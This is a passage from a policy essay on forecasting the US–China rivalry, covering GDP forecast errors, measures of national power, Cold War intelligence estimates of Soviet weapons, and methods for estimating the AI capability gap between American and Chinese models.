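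These forecasts also change. In the team's first version, Fernández-Villaverde, Ohanian and Yao (2023) forecast that China would level off at 44 percent of American income. Three months later, *Neoclassical China* (2023) forecast that American growth would probably pass China's in 20 years, or about 2043. Within two and a half years, the forecast date had moved about nine years earlier, although the basic method was the same.

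### The usual error over ten and twenty years

Growth rates across countries have a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, and knowing a country's past growth and income brings a forecaster's error only a little below that. The best of Pritchett and Summers' regressions has an error of about 1.8 points for average growth over ten years and 1.6 points over twenty. In Müller and colleagues' 50-year forecasts, the 67 percent range for the average country is 2.7 points wide, or about 1.35 points either side.

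| Years ahead | Typical error in average yearly growth | Resulting error in the size of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 points | 20% larger or 16% smaller than forecast |
| 20 | 1.6 points | 37% larger or 27% smaller |
| 50 | 1.35 points | 96% larger or 49% smaller |

As a forecast covers more years, the error in the growth rate shrinks, but the error in the economy's size grows because a small miss compounds for longer. About one forecast in three would miss by more than the typical error. The error figures are for income per person in countries of all kinds, and growth in a steady rich country is easier to forecast. For the United States, the 50-year error in the growth rate is about one percentage point.

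Suppose a forecaster expects China's dollar GDP to grow 2 points a year faster than America's. If the forecast for China's annual growth is off by 1.6 points in either direction, China's GDP could overtake America's in anywhere from 12 to 104 years, even if the forecast for American growth is exactly right.

### How much AI will add

All of these error estimates come from a period before advanced AI, and economists' guesses about how much it will add to growth differ enormously. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed academic economists, staff of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with excellent track records and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year. That is faster than the standard forecasts from government agencies and private firms, which are 2.0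 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run, but it is not unprecedented.

The researchers then asked about a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Economists expected growth of 3.5 percent, and the experts as a whole expected about 4 percent. America grew at about that pace after the Second World War.

The other estimates that Karger and colleagues review differ widely. At the low end, Arnon's 2025 projection from the Wharton Budget Model has AI raising GDP by a total of 1.5 percent by 2035. A 2025 OECD study expects AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 points to annual productivity growth for a decade in the countries most exposed to it, or 4 to 14 percent in total. Acemoglu (2024) expected about 0.07 extra points a year, while Korinek (2024) modelled an economy after AGI in which productivity could grow by more than 18 percent a year. An economy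 growing at 18 percent doubles in about four years, compared with 28 years at 2.5 percent.

Karger and colleagues found that experts differed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive, so better AI models alone won't settle the disagreement. Those who expect small gains point out that companies take years to reorganise around a new technology, and that jobs AI can't do limit growth in total output. Those who expect explosive growth think AI will also do the research, so that each advance speeds up the next. Regression to the mean favours the cautious side, since every past burst of very fast growth faded. But most of those bursts came from poorer countries adopting techniques invented elsewhere, or from oil and other resources, so they are weak evidence about a technology that might invent new techniques itself.

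AI already affects short-range forecasts, mostly through spending on data centres and chips. In October 2026, the IMF raised its 2026 world growth forecast by 0.1 percentage points to 3.1 percent because gains from the AI investment boom outweighed damage from the conflict in the Middle East, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

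## From economic size to national power

If China's GDP matches America's in 2045, as Cebr now forecasts, China would still have to feed, house and police more than three times as many people from the same output. Political scientists disagree about how much that matters. Depending on the measure, current figures put China's power at anywhere from a ninth of America's to nearly twice America's.

### The Composite Index of National Capability

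The usual measure of national power in academic work on war is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). It averages a country's shares of the world total in six quantities, with equal weight. J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey published its first data in 1972, in a study of wars between major powers from 1820 to 1965. The current edition, Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, covers every state from 1816 to 2022.

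The table repeats the calculation with rounded public figures for 2022. It counts everyone who lives in a town or city, while the project counts only people in cities of 100,000 or more.

| Component | China's share of the world | US share |
|---|---|---|
| Total population | 18% | 4% |
| Urban population | 20% | 6% |
| Iron and steel production | 54% | 4% |
| Energy consumption | 26% | 16% |
| Military spending | 13% | 39% |
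| Military personnel | 10% | 7% |
| Average | 23.5% | 12.7% |

China leads on five of the six components of the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). Its score passed that of the United States around the turn of the century, when its economy was little more than a tenth the size of America's at market exchange rates. By 2012 China scored about 0.22 and the United States 0.14. The Soviet Union also scored higher than the United States for most of the 1970s and 1980s.

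Much of China's lead comes from steel. In Singer's period, steel production was a good guide to how many guns, ships and railways a country could build, but a large part of China's steel has gone into apartment blocks. Without steel, the averages would be 17.4 percent for China and 14.4 percent for the United States. The index also counts population twice, as total and urban population, and doesn't measure output per person. A country that burns more coal to make the same goods gets a higher score.

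The index is also sensitive to data errors. A typo once put the number of Russian military personnel in 2000 at 15.2 million instead of 1.004 million. Correlates of War reports that correcting it lowered Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05.

### Beckley's net resources

Michael Beckley, who later co-wrote the peaking-power thesis, proposed a different measure in *The Power of Nations* (2018). He argued that GDP and CINC count a country's resources without deducting what it spends on policing, protecting and serving its own people. A poor country with a billion people may have a huge output but very little left over. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a set of reviews of his 2018 book, describes the approach as a balance sheet of assets and liabilities.

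Nobody has such a balance sheet for every country over 200 years, so Beckley used GDP multiplied by GDP per person as a proxy. GDP represents the size of a country's resources, and GDP per person represents how efficiently it uses them, including in its armed forces. The product equals GDP² ÷ population, so doubling GDP with the same population quadruples the score, and doubling the population with the same GDP halves it.

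Beckley checked how often the side with more resources won wars and disputes involving great powers over the past two centuries. His measure identified the winner more often than the gross measures did. He also replaced CINC with his measure in studies from leading journals, and in most of them the statistical model then fitted the data better.

He followed a few long rivalries in more detail, choosing ones where gross and net measures disagreed. The table below compares the rivals by GDP and by the product, using Angus Maddison's price-adjusted estimates.

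| Richer country against poorer one | GDP, richer ÷ poorer | Beckley's product, richer ÷ poorer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and China, 1850 | 0.26 | 1.0 | Britain won wars that ended in 1842 and 1860 |
| Japan and China, 1890 | 0.20 | 0.37 | Japan won in 1895 |
| Germany and Russia, 1913 | 1.0 | 2.5 | Russia left the war defeated in 1918 |
| Japan and China, 1937 | 0.56 | 2.2 | Japan took much of China but could not make it surrender |
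| United States and Soviet Union, 1973 | 2.3 | 6.4 | The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 |

The product matches what happened better than GDP does in almost every row. It still shows only a tie for Britain in 1850, and on these estimates it favours China in the 1890s, when Japan won easily. This is partly because Qing China could not turn its output into taxes and a modern navy, and neither measure includes a government's ability to do that.

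The larger test is limited in two ways. First, the gross and net measures disagree mainly when a big poor country faces a smaller rich one, so which measure does better depends on a few countries, above all China and Russia. Second, CINC is a weak benchmark. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (2019), Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel found that the ratio of two countries' CINC scores was barely better than guessing at predicting how military disputes would end. A machine-learning model they trained on the same six components did about ten times better. The underlying data therefore carry some information about power, but an equal-weight average loses most of it.

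### The ratio under each measure

In the IMF's October figures for 2026, GDP per person is $95,212 in the United States and $15,371 in China, or $31,786 in China at PPP. These figures and the GDP totals give the ratios below. The CINC row uses the approximate shares for 2022.

| Measure | China as a percentage of the United States | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| CINC | about 185% | China |
| GDP at PPP | 136% | China |
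| GDP at market exchange rates | 66% | United States |
| Beckley's product at PPP | 46% | United States |
| Beckley's product at market exchange rates | 11% | United States |

PPP is the fairer basis for Beckley's product, because the historical data behind his test adjust for prices. The choice matters more for the product than for GDP alone, because the product squares GDP. Moving from market rates to PPP roughly doubles China's GDP and more than quadruples its score.

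By the same formula, China's GDP would have to be √4.1, or about 2.02, times America's for the two countries to be equal, because China has 4.1 times as many people. At PPP it is 1.36 times America's. If China's GDP grew two percentage points a year faster than America's, it would reach the required ratio in about 20 years at PPP and about 56 years at market exchange rates. If the two economies were the same size in 2045, as Cebr expects, the United States would still lead on Beckley's product by more than three to one.

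Population decline, usually presented as a Chinese weakness in race arguments, raises China's score on GDP multiplied by GDP per capita if output holds up. On the UN's central projection, China will have 3.3 times as many people as the United States in 2050, and the GDP it needs to match the American score falls to about 1.8 times America's. However, the measure counts every person as the same cost, while a pensioner costs a government more than a worker does.

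### Objections

Multiplying GDP by GDP per person, as Beckley does, gives strange results for small rich countries. At PPP, Taiwan's score for 2026 is level with India's, and Singapore's is above Turkey's. At market exchange rates, Ireland scores about eight times as high as India. Multinational companies inflate Ireland's GDP by booking profits there for tax reasons, but that explains only part of the gap. The multiplication is a rough way of subtracting costs, and it penalises a poor country far more than actual subtraction does.

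In *Bread Before Guns or Butter* (2020), Therese Anders, Christopher Fariss and Jonathan Markowitz instead subtract about $3 a day for each person, roughly the cost of subsistence, and call the remainder surplus domestic product. On the IMF's PPP figures, this leaves China with about $43 trillion and the United States with $32 trillion, a Chinese lead of about a third. The two methods start from the same idea but reach opposite rankings because they differ over how much a population needs. With a simple subtraction, the United States comes out ahead only if the deduction exceeds about $11,250 per person a year, or $31 a day. Chinese citizens certainly expect more than subsistence from their government, but a government at war can make its citizens accept less, as the Soviet Union did in the 1940s.

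DCReport's *U.S. Ranks #2 as China Pulls Ahead* (2026) treats GDP at PPP as the more useful measure of economic strength, and calculates that China's economy grew by just under $1 trillion in the first half of 2026, compared with a little over $300 billion for America's. PPP suits soldiers' pay, shipyards and power stations, because China pays for them in yuan at Chinese prices. It is less suitable for imported oil or foreign chipmaking machines, which China buys at market exchange rates. An AI programme needs both domestic and imported goods, so neither GDP at PPP nor GDP at market rates fits it well.

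A rival can also be dangerous without matching American power. The Soviet Union's score on Beckley's product was about 16 percent of the American score in 1973, yet the United States spent decades and trillions of dollars competing with it. China's score is 46 percent of the American one today. Jennifer Lind (2024) compares China with the great powers of the past two centuries and concludes that the world is bipolar again. Her conclusion and Beckley's measure can both be right, because she assesses whether China qualifies as a superpower and he measures how far it trails the United States.

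All of these measures would also miss most of what matters in an AI race argument. CINC counts steel but not chips. GDP counts a data centre at its construction cost, whether or not the owner could replace it if a foreign government cut off the chip supply. Anthropic estimates that tighter export controls would leave the United States with about eleven times as much compute as China's AI sector, a gap that none of the five ratios above reflects. The ratios also don't reflect Taiwan's place in the chip supply, except through its GDP. Even accurate forecasts of economic size are therefore little help to someone who expects AI to decide the balance of power within a few years.

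### Ding's case for adoption

Counting chips and models would still leave out how widely a country uses them. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that past contests between great powers were decided by how widely each country used general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have uses in almost every industry. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, summarises Ding's claim as saying that long-run growth depends on broad adoption across many sectors. The older view, leading-sector theory, is that a country rises by being first in a few new industries and collecting the profits.

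His main example is the late nineteenth century, when Germany led the world in chemicals but the United States pulled ahead in productivity. Machine tools and interchangeable parts spread across American industries, and American colleges trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers who could install and adapt them. A century later, Japan took the lead in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States, but American firms used computers more widely.

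Ding focuses on economic power because a state can convert it into other kinds. He calls it "the most fungible aspect of power" in the ChinaTalk interview *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*. So his argument goes back to GDP, but it implies that forecasters should watch how widely a country uses new technology. A country can lead in patents and published research and still grow slowly if its hospitals, small factories and local governments don't use the results. Ding thinks this describes China better than America. In an interview with The Wire China, he argued that political leaders were focusing on the wrong things in AI and that the United States was better than China at spreading key technologies.

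If Ding is right, a lead of several months in the best model matters much less than the AI race argument assumes, and programmes that train engineers and help ordinary firms adopt AI matter more. That would weaken the case for a crash programme to reach AGI first. Competition would still matter, because a country can also lose on adoption. In Anthropic's unfavourable scenario for 2028, Chinese models spread faster through China's economy and army, and China's output of industrial robots suggests that at least its factories are not slow to adopt new technology.

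The evidence for Ding's theory comes from a handful of countries over two centuries, and each of his technologies took decades to spread. Factories had to be rebuilt around electric motors before electricity raised output much. AI might spread as slowly, since companies still have to reorganise their work, satisfy regulators and win over their staff. But AI agents can do some of the work of adoption, such as writing the software that connects a model to a company's records. If they can do most of it, the country with the best models could also be the first to use them throughout its economy, and Ding's historical cases would be a poor guide. An eight-month lead in models could matter much less than a ten-year gap in adoption if managers and regulators remain the bottleneck.

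## Cold War estimates of Soviet weapons

The size of a rival's economy is a poor guide to when the rival will have a particular weapon, so after 1945 American intelligence agencies forecast Soviet weapons directly. Many of their estimates are now public. The agencies expected the first Soviet atomic bomb years later than it came, and they expected far more bombers and long-range missiles than the Soviet Union built.

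### The atomic bomb

The Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), which became the CIA's first analytical office, forecast in October 1946 that the Soviet Union would produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) found that ORE's later forecasts were more precise and less accurate. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a July memorandum from CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter to President Truman, gave mid-1950 as the earliest date "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable. The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, 13 months after the CIA had estimated that a bomb was probably five years away. ORE repeated the mid-1953 date five days before the test and, according to Burr (2009), again three weeks after it, because it did not yet know that the test had happened.

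Other American guesses were worse. According to War on the Rocks, General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, expected the Soviets to take 20 years, and Truman thought they would never build a bomb. Some Air Force officers may have predicted the date correctly, but Air Force intelligence agreed to the July 1948 memorandum and issued a joint estimate with much the same dates six weeks before the test. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010) nevertheless credits the Air Force as the only institution to get the date right.

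Analysts had almost no information from inside the Soviet programme, so they used America's history as a timetable. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviets had at most a small pilot reactor, like the one that American scientists first ran in December 1942. The United States had needed 31 months to get from that reactor to its first test. The same interval gave the Soviets a date of January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit". The Soviets tested their first bomb four months before that. A country that copies a weapon can move faster than the one that invented it, because it knows that the weapon works. The Soviets also had captured German scientists and spies in the American project, who by Burr's account saved them a year or two. ORE believed until at least 1950 that the spying had not helped them.

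The analysts' other main input was the Soviet uranium supply. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little good ore. Then a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that it was making 30 tons a month of distilled calcium, which is pure enough to separate uranium metal from ore. The United States made 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. The shipments were large enough for the Soviets to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts knew this, but they believed Soviet ore reserves could not support such a large programme and concluded that it must be going badly. They were wrong to trust the old surveys over the new shipping records, because the Soviets were already mining usable ore in the Urals.

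No armed service's budget depended on a late date for the Soviet bomb. Low estimates of Soviet progress mostly reassured American leaders, and Houghton (2013) argues in *The Principal Uncertainty* that this reassurance did harm. Leaders thought they had years to spare, so they were slow to rebuild their atomic intelligence, and the poor intelligence kept the estimates low. The CIA also had a reputation to protect. Hillenkoetter told Congress that the error was only "a few months", which was true of the earliest date the CIA had given but not of the later date it had called most probable, which the committee's chairman then read out.

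American scientists had made the opposite mistake about Germany during the Second World War. They feared that the German bomb project was well ahead of their own, until an American intelligence team found evidence in 1944 that it was far behind.

The Air Force detected the Soviet test by flying filters through the air over the northern Pacific to catch radioactive dust. Its monitoring network had been running routinely only since that spring, and natural events had caused all 111 of its earlier alerts. In April 1950 NSC 68, an interagency report, called for massive military spending, partly in response to the Soviet bomb. By then, US intelligence had shifted from underestimating Soviet capabilities to overestimating them. Within six weeks of the test, Air Force intelligence judged that the Soviets could already deliver atomic bombs to the northwestern United States, although they still had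 only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951.

### The bomber gap

American intelligence next had to estimate how many aircraft the Soviets would build to carry their bombs to America. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bisons, a new long-range jet bomber, flying past in three groups. Air Force intelligence assumed the Soviets had about twice as many as they flew. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a history of these estimates, concludes that the Soviets probably had about ten and flew them past the stand more than once.

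The air show seemed to confirm a calculation that analysts were already making, which the journalist Fred Kaplan describes in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the period. One Moscow factory built all the Bison bombers, and analysts worked out its floor space from German wartime photographs. They assumed that it ran two shifts, built the planes in batches of ten and grew more efficient at a predictable rate, and that the Soviets would later open a second factory. These assumptions gave an estimate of about 500 bombers by the early 1960s. American targeting studies also suggested that the Soviets would need about 500 to hit all the targets analysts supposed they had. The two figures appeared to support each other, but both depended on assumptions about Soviet aims.

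In a joint National Intelligence Estimate of March 1956, U.S. intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had about 75 heavy bombers and forecast that it would have 700 in mid-1959. The agencies acknowledged that their current evidence was incomplete and that they had relied partly on how Soviet leaders might see their own needs. The 1957 edition cut the figure for 1959 to between 250 and 450, and the 1958 edition cut it to between 100 and 150, according to *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, which the president's son wrote as a White House aide. The Soviets built fewer than 100 Bison heavy bombers in all and kept about 100 of another type, the Bear, in service.

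The estimate fell because analysts found better evidence. CIA economists under Edward Proctor studied the tail numbers on Bison bombers that attachés had photographed near the factory. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. This suggested that the factory was probably building batches of five rather than ten, which halved the estimate of its output. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small.

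In the summer of 1956, the new U-2 spy plane photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases, and analysts found no Bison bombers at any of them, according to the Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)*. The Air Force had claimed the Soviets had almost 100. The CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* treats these photographs as the end of the controversy, but the 1957 estimate still forecast that the Soviets would have 400 to 600 bombers in 1960. CIA director Allen Dulles was reluctant to overrule the Air Force, which supplied most of the data.

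The Air Force wanted more bombers, and a large Soviet fleet was the best argument for them. The Army competed for the same money, and its intelligence staff sided with the CIA. The government sped up production of the B-52 bomber until it found that the threat was exaggerated, according to Weapons and Warfare, but by then it had bought the extra planes.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a warhead between continents. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That November American intelligence forecast that the Soviets would have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if they rushed. The United States planned to have 65 of its own by 1961. According to Kaplan, Air Force analysts produced the Soviet figure by taking their failed forecast of 500 bombers and changing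 "bombers" to "ICBMs".

Later estimates reused the bomber methods. The forecast that the agencies approved in February 1960 assumed one missile factory at the low end and two at the high end. An annex to the June 1961 estimate, CIA (1961), acknowledged that missile figures relied much more on indirect evidence and on ideas about Soviet military thinking than bomber figures did.

The table compares these forecasts with the number of ICBM launchers the Soviets turned out to have. Most of the figures come from a once-secret CIA history that Bird and Bird reprint. Some of the August 1960 figures come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

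| Estimate | Soviet launchers, mid-1961 | Soviet launchers, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960, joint | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960, CIA | 150 | 400 |
| August 1960, Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961, joint | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| June 1961, Air Force | at least 120 | 550 |
| June 1961, Army and Navy | "a few" | 100–200 |
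| Actual number | 4 | 91 |

The June 1961 figures for mid-1961 were estimates of current forces, and the joint one was still more than ten times too high. The Soviets had decided not to deploy their first ICBM widely because its fuel could not stay in the rocket for long and it needed enormous support facilities. American analysts took continued Soviet testing of the missile as a sign that the Soviets would deploy it in large numbers.

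Some evidence suggested that the forecast of hundreds of Soviet missiles was too high. By August 1958 the CIA had counted only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made America's Atlas missile, reasoned that a missile needs about 20 tests before it is ready. He accepted the forecast, so he concluded that the CIA was missing tests. CIA analysts gradually came to believe that the count was right and the forecast was wrong. Proctor's deputy, Roland Inlow, calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to half a million construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of them. In 1960 an interagency group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range. Officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers, answered that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barns and monasteries.

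The lack of evidence for a large Soviet missile force fitted both a small force and a well-hidden one, so US intelligence agencies could rule out a large force only by looking everywhere the missiles might be. U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country when the Soviets shot one down in May 1960, which ended the flights. In August 1960 the first successful Corona satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and Britain, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing about his missiles. By September Corona had photographed enough of the country for the agencies to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

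Almost everyone who argued for a high or low estimate of Soviet missiles had something to gain from it. The Air Force wanted thousands of missiles, and Convair wanted the contracts to build them. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary who was preparing to run for president, complained in *Letter From Senator Symington to Eisenhower* that the CIA "vastly understates Soviet testing". The Army and Navy gained from low estimates because money spent on Air Force missiles could not go to them. Their estimates were the closest to the truth, but their colleagues had reason to discount them. The head of naval intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb.

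In 1958 President Eisenhower asked an aide to find out what had happened to the bomber gap. The aide traced it to mistaken assumptions, including one about a second factory that the Soviets never built. Eisenhower then felt more secure in resisting demands to close a missile gap.

### What remained after the estimates fell

Bird and Bird count about a dozen strategic weapons programmes that the United States started or sped up at the same time after Sputnik. They judge that the United States was ahead in ICBMs by 1961, and probably as early as 1959. The corrected estimate influenced spending by giving officials a better basis for choosing among these programmes in 1962 and 1963. But the country still built more than 1,000 ICBMs. The 1972 arms agreement with the Soviet Union set the American ceiling at 1,054 (NATO, 1973), which is more than eleven times the number of Soviet launchers in mid-1963.

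The Soviet ceiling in that agreement was 1,618. In March 1963 the American agencies had found no sign that the Soviets were trying even to match the United States in intercontinental weapons, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963). That may have been right at the time, but it did not stay true through the decade. Analysts could use satellites to count existing launch sites, but not to learn what Soviet leaders would later decide to build. The later Soviet build-up gave Americans a new reason to keep missiles they had ordered partly because of a wrong estimate.

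### The case for estimating high

Bird and Bird call the missile estimates "reasonable, although erroneous", and a good argument supports that view. Suppose that being unprepared for a real threat is 20 times as bad as the expense of preparing. Preparing is then worthwhile if the threat has more than a 5 percent chance of being real. In early 1960 nobody could put the chance of a large Soviet missile force that low. The agencies calculated that such a force could cripple most of America's bomber bases in 1961, which would have left the United States with little to deter an attack.

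However, this argument justifies careful preparation without requiring a higher estimate. Analysts could have reported that they thought the Soviets probably had few missiles but couldn't rule out 150. In August 1960 even the lowest forecast for mid-1961 was more than twelve times too high, so even officials who read the whole range were misled. Analysts at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, tried to allow for uncertainty by testing their conclusions against attacks with only 150 or 250 missiles, but they saw only Air Force figures and did not know that other agencies expected 50.

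Some precautions depend less than others on the number of enemy missiles. Bombers on airborne alert and missiles on submarines would be hard to destroy whether the Soviets had 4 launchers or 400. The Air Force adopted the precautions that justified buying more bombers, but resisted putting bombers in hardened shelters. It said shelters would cost too much, but Kaplan thinks it feared they would weaken the case for a bigger fleet.

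High estimates also helped Khrushchev. He spent years claiming a missile force he didn't have, and American fears made the claim more believable while he pressed the West to give up its position in Berlin. The September 1961 estimate exposed the bluff as the Berlin crisis neared its peak.

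## Forecasts of the AI gap between the United States and China

Satellite photographs eventually let American analysts count Soviet missiles, but they can't show how capable an AI model is. To estimate the AI gap between the United States and China, people instead compare test scores or inputs such as chips, electricity and researchers. Published estimates from tests in 2026 ranged from no gap to about eight months, while a comparison of chips alone gives a gap of more than two years.

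### Turning test scores into months

One way to measure the gap is to give American and Chinese models the same tests and work out how long ago an American model did as well as China's best. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines each model's results on many tests into one score. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

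Converting scores into months is imprecise. R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, scored 139.3. OpenAI had released o1-mini, which scored 136.6, four months earlier and o1, which scored 142.7, one month earlier, according to Epoch AI. R1 was therefore between one and four months behind, or about three if scores rose steadily between the two American releases. R1's margin of error overlaps with those of both OpenAI models.

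The estimated gap also depends on the date. In July 2025 Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3, slightly more than Google's best model had scored four months earlier. In November Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot, scored 145.1. Chinese scores had not risen since July, while the best American score had gone from about 147 to 154. The Chinese lag behind that same Google model had therefore grown to over seven months.

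CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department, scores AI models much as some exams score students. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped function that equals one half when ability and difficulty match. It finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 tests. On its scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That difference multiplies the odds by more than 12, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

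CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind leading American models, while DeepSeek's own results put it level with American models that were two months old. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On three mathematics competitions, V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96 to 100, too close to the maximum to show much difference. On a private CAISI test of translating software between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, and neither company could have trained on the private ones, so its estimate is more believable.

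Percentages are harder to interpret than months. Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7 percent in March 2026 and called it "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) compares this with 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, but those numbers are on different scales. A gap in percentage points means one model answered that many more questions in a hundred correctly. In earlier editions, the index took its headline percentage from ratings on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Arena's ratings start from an arbitrary number. If the site added 1,000 points to every rating, a 2.7 percent gap between models rated around 1,500 would become about 1.6 percent, with no change in the models.

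### What test scores leave out

Public tests cover only the models that outsiders can use. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners, and OpenAI has an internal model that predicts text better than anything it has released (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Chinese labs may be holding models back too. The true gap between the best models in each country could be longer or shorter than the public one, and nobody outside the companies can check.

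Scores also don't show whether a developer used distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese labs of doing this with millions of exchanges with American models, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A distilled model can come close to the stronger model on common tests even if its developer could not have built the stronger model, but it may do worse on rarer skills. The Decoder, a German technology site, says distillation may explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed American models by a wide margin on cyberattack tests in 2026.

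Some widely quoted figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, whatever their country. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found a four-month gap, one month longer than Epoch had found in October 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute puts the gap for open models at four to seven months, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models, so these figures are relevant to the gap between the two countries, but they aren't estimates of it.

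Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark is a product of its era, so using one set to compare models from different years is a mistake. A follower can catch up on the old tests just as the leader moves on to tasks those tests don't include.

### Chips, money, researchers and electricity

Inputs change more slowly than scores, which makes them attractive to forecasters. The most direct is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about 4.2 × 10²⁴ calculations for Kimi K2 Thinking. It estimates, more speculatively, that Elon Musk's xAI used about 120 times as many for Grok 4, released four months earlier. Grok 4 scored 147.4 on the index and Kimi 145.1, a difference within the margins of error. OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, used five times as much compute as Kimi and scored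 almost 20 points lower. A forecaster judging by training compute alone would have put Moonshot more than two and a half years behind.

National chip stocks show what a country could train next. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has landed in the United States and about 10 percent in China. They also found that the capacity added each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year. If both countries' stocks grew at that rate, the American lead in time would be

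years of lead = ln(72 ÷ 10) ÷ ln(2.5)

or about 26 months. The measured gap in scores is a third of that or less. Chinese labs have made up the rest through more efficient methods, ideas that leak or appear in published papers, and distillation. The count of chips by country also leaves out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, and probably some smuggled chips.

The gap in private AI investment is even wider. The Next Web reports $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. The Chinese figure excludes much state funding and what large companies spend on their own data centres. China leads in AI patents, with 69.7 percent of the world's filings, and in publications, with 23.2 percent, but these counts weight trivial patents and breakthroughs equally. China's greatest advantage is in electricity, which helps AI development only if the country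 has the chips to use it.

### Forecasts from 2018 to 2024

Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who used to run Google in China, published the best-known early forecast in *AI Superpowers* (2018). He divided AI into four fields, estimated the current balance between the two countries in each, and forecast the balance five years later.

| Field | Balance in 2018 (China : US) | Lee's forecast for about 2023 |
|---|---|---|
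| Internet services, such as recommendations | 50 : 50 | 60 : 40 |
| Business uses, such as lending decisions | 10 : 90 | 30 : 70 |
| Perception, such as face recognition | 60 : 40 | 80 : 20 |
| Robots and self-driving cars | 10 : 90 | 50 : 50 |

Lee thought that the age of discovery in AI was giving way to an age of implementation, in which plentiful data and hard-working entrepreneurs would matter more than elite researchers. His forecasts for face recognition and self-driving cars look reasonable, though he didn't say how to score them. But the most important advance of those five years was the large language model, which fits none of his four fields and came from American research and very large amounts of compute. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, no Chinese company had anything comparable. In 2025 Lee, who by then ran his own AI company, said China was three months behind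 in some core technologies, down from six to nine months.

In *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* (2020), the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called China a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in commercial and military AI. By 2023 the view that China lagged was common. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and in June 2023 Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* that Chinese language models were two or three years behind. Schmidt also said in May 2024 that the United States was two or three years ahead, but that December he said China had caught up remarkably in six months.

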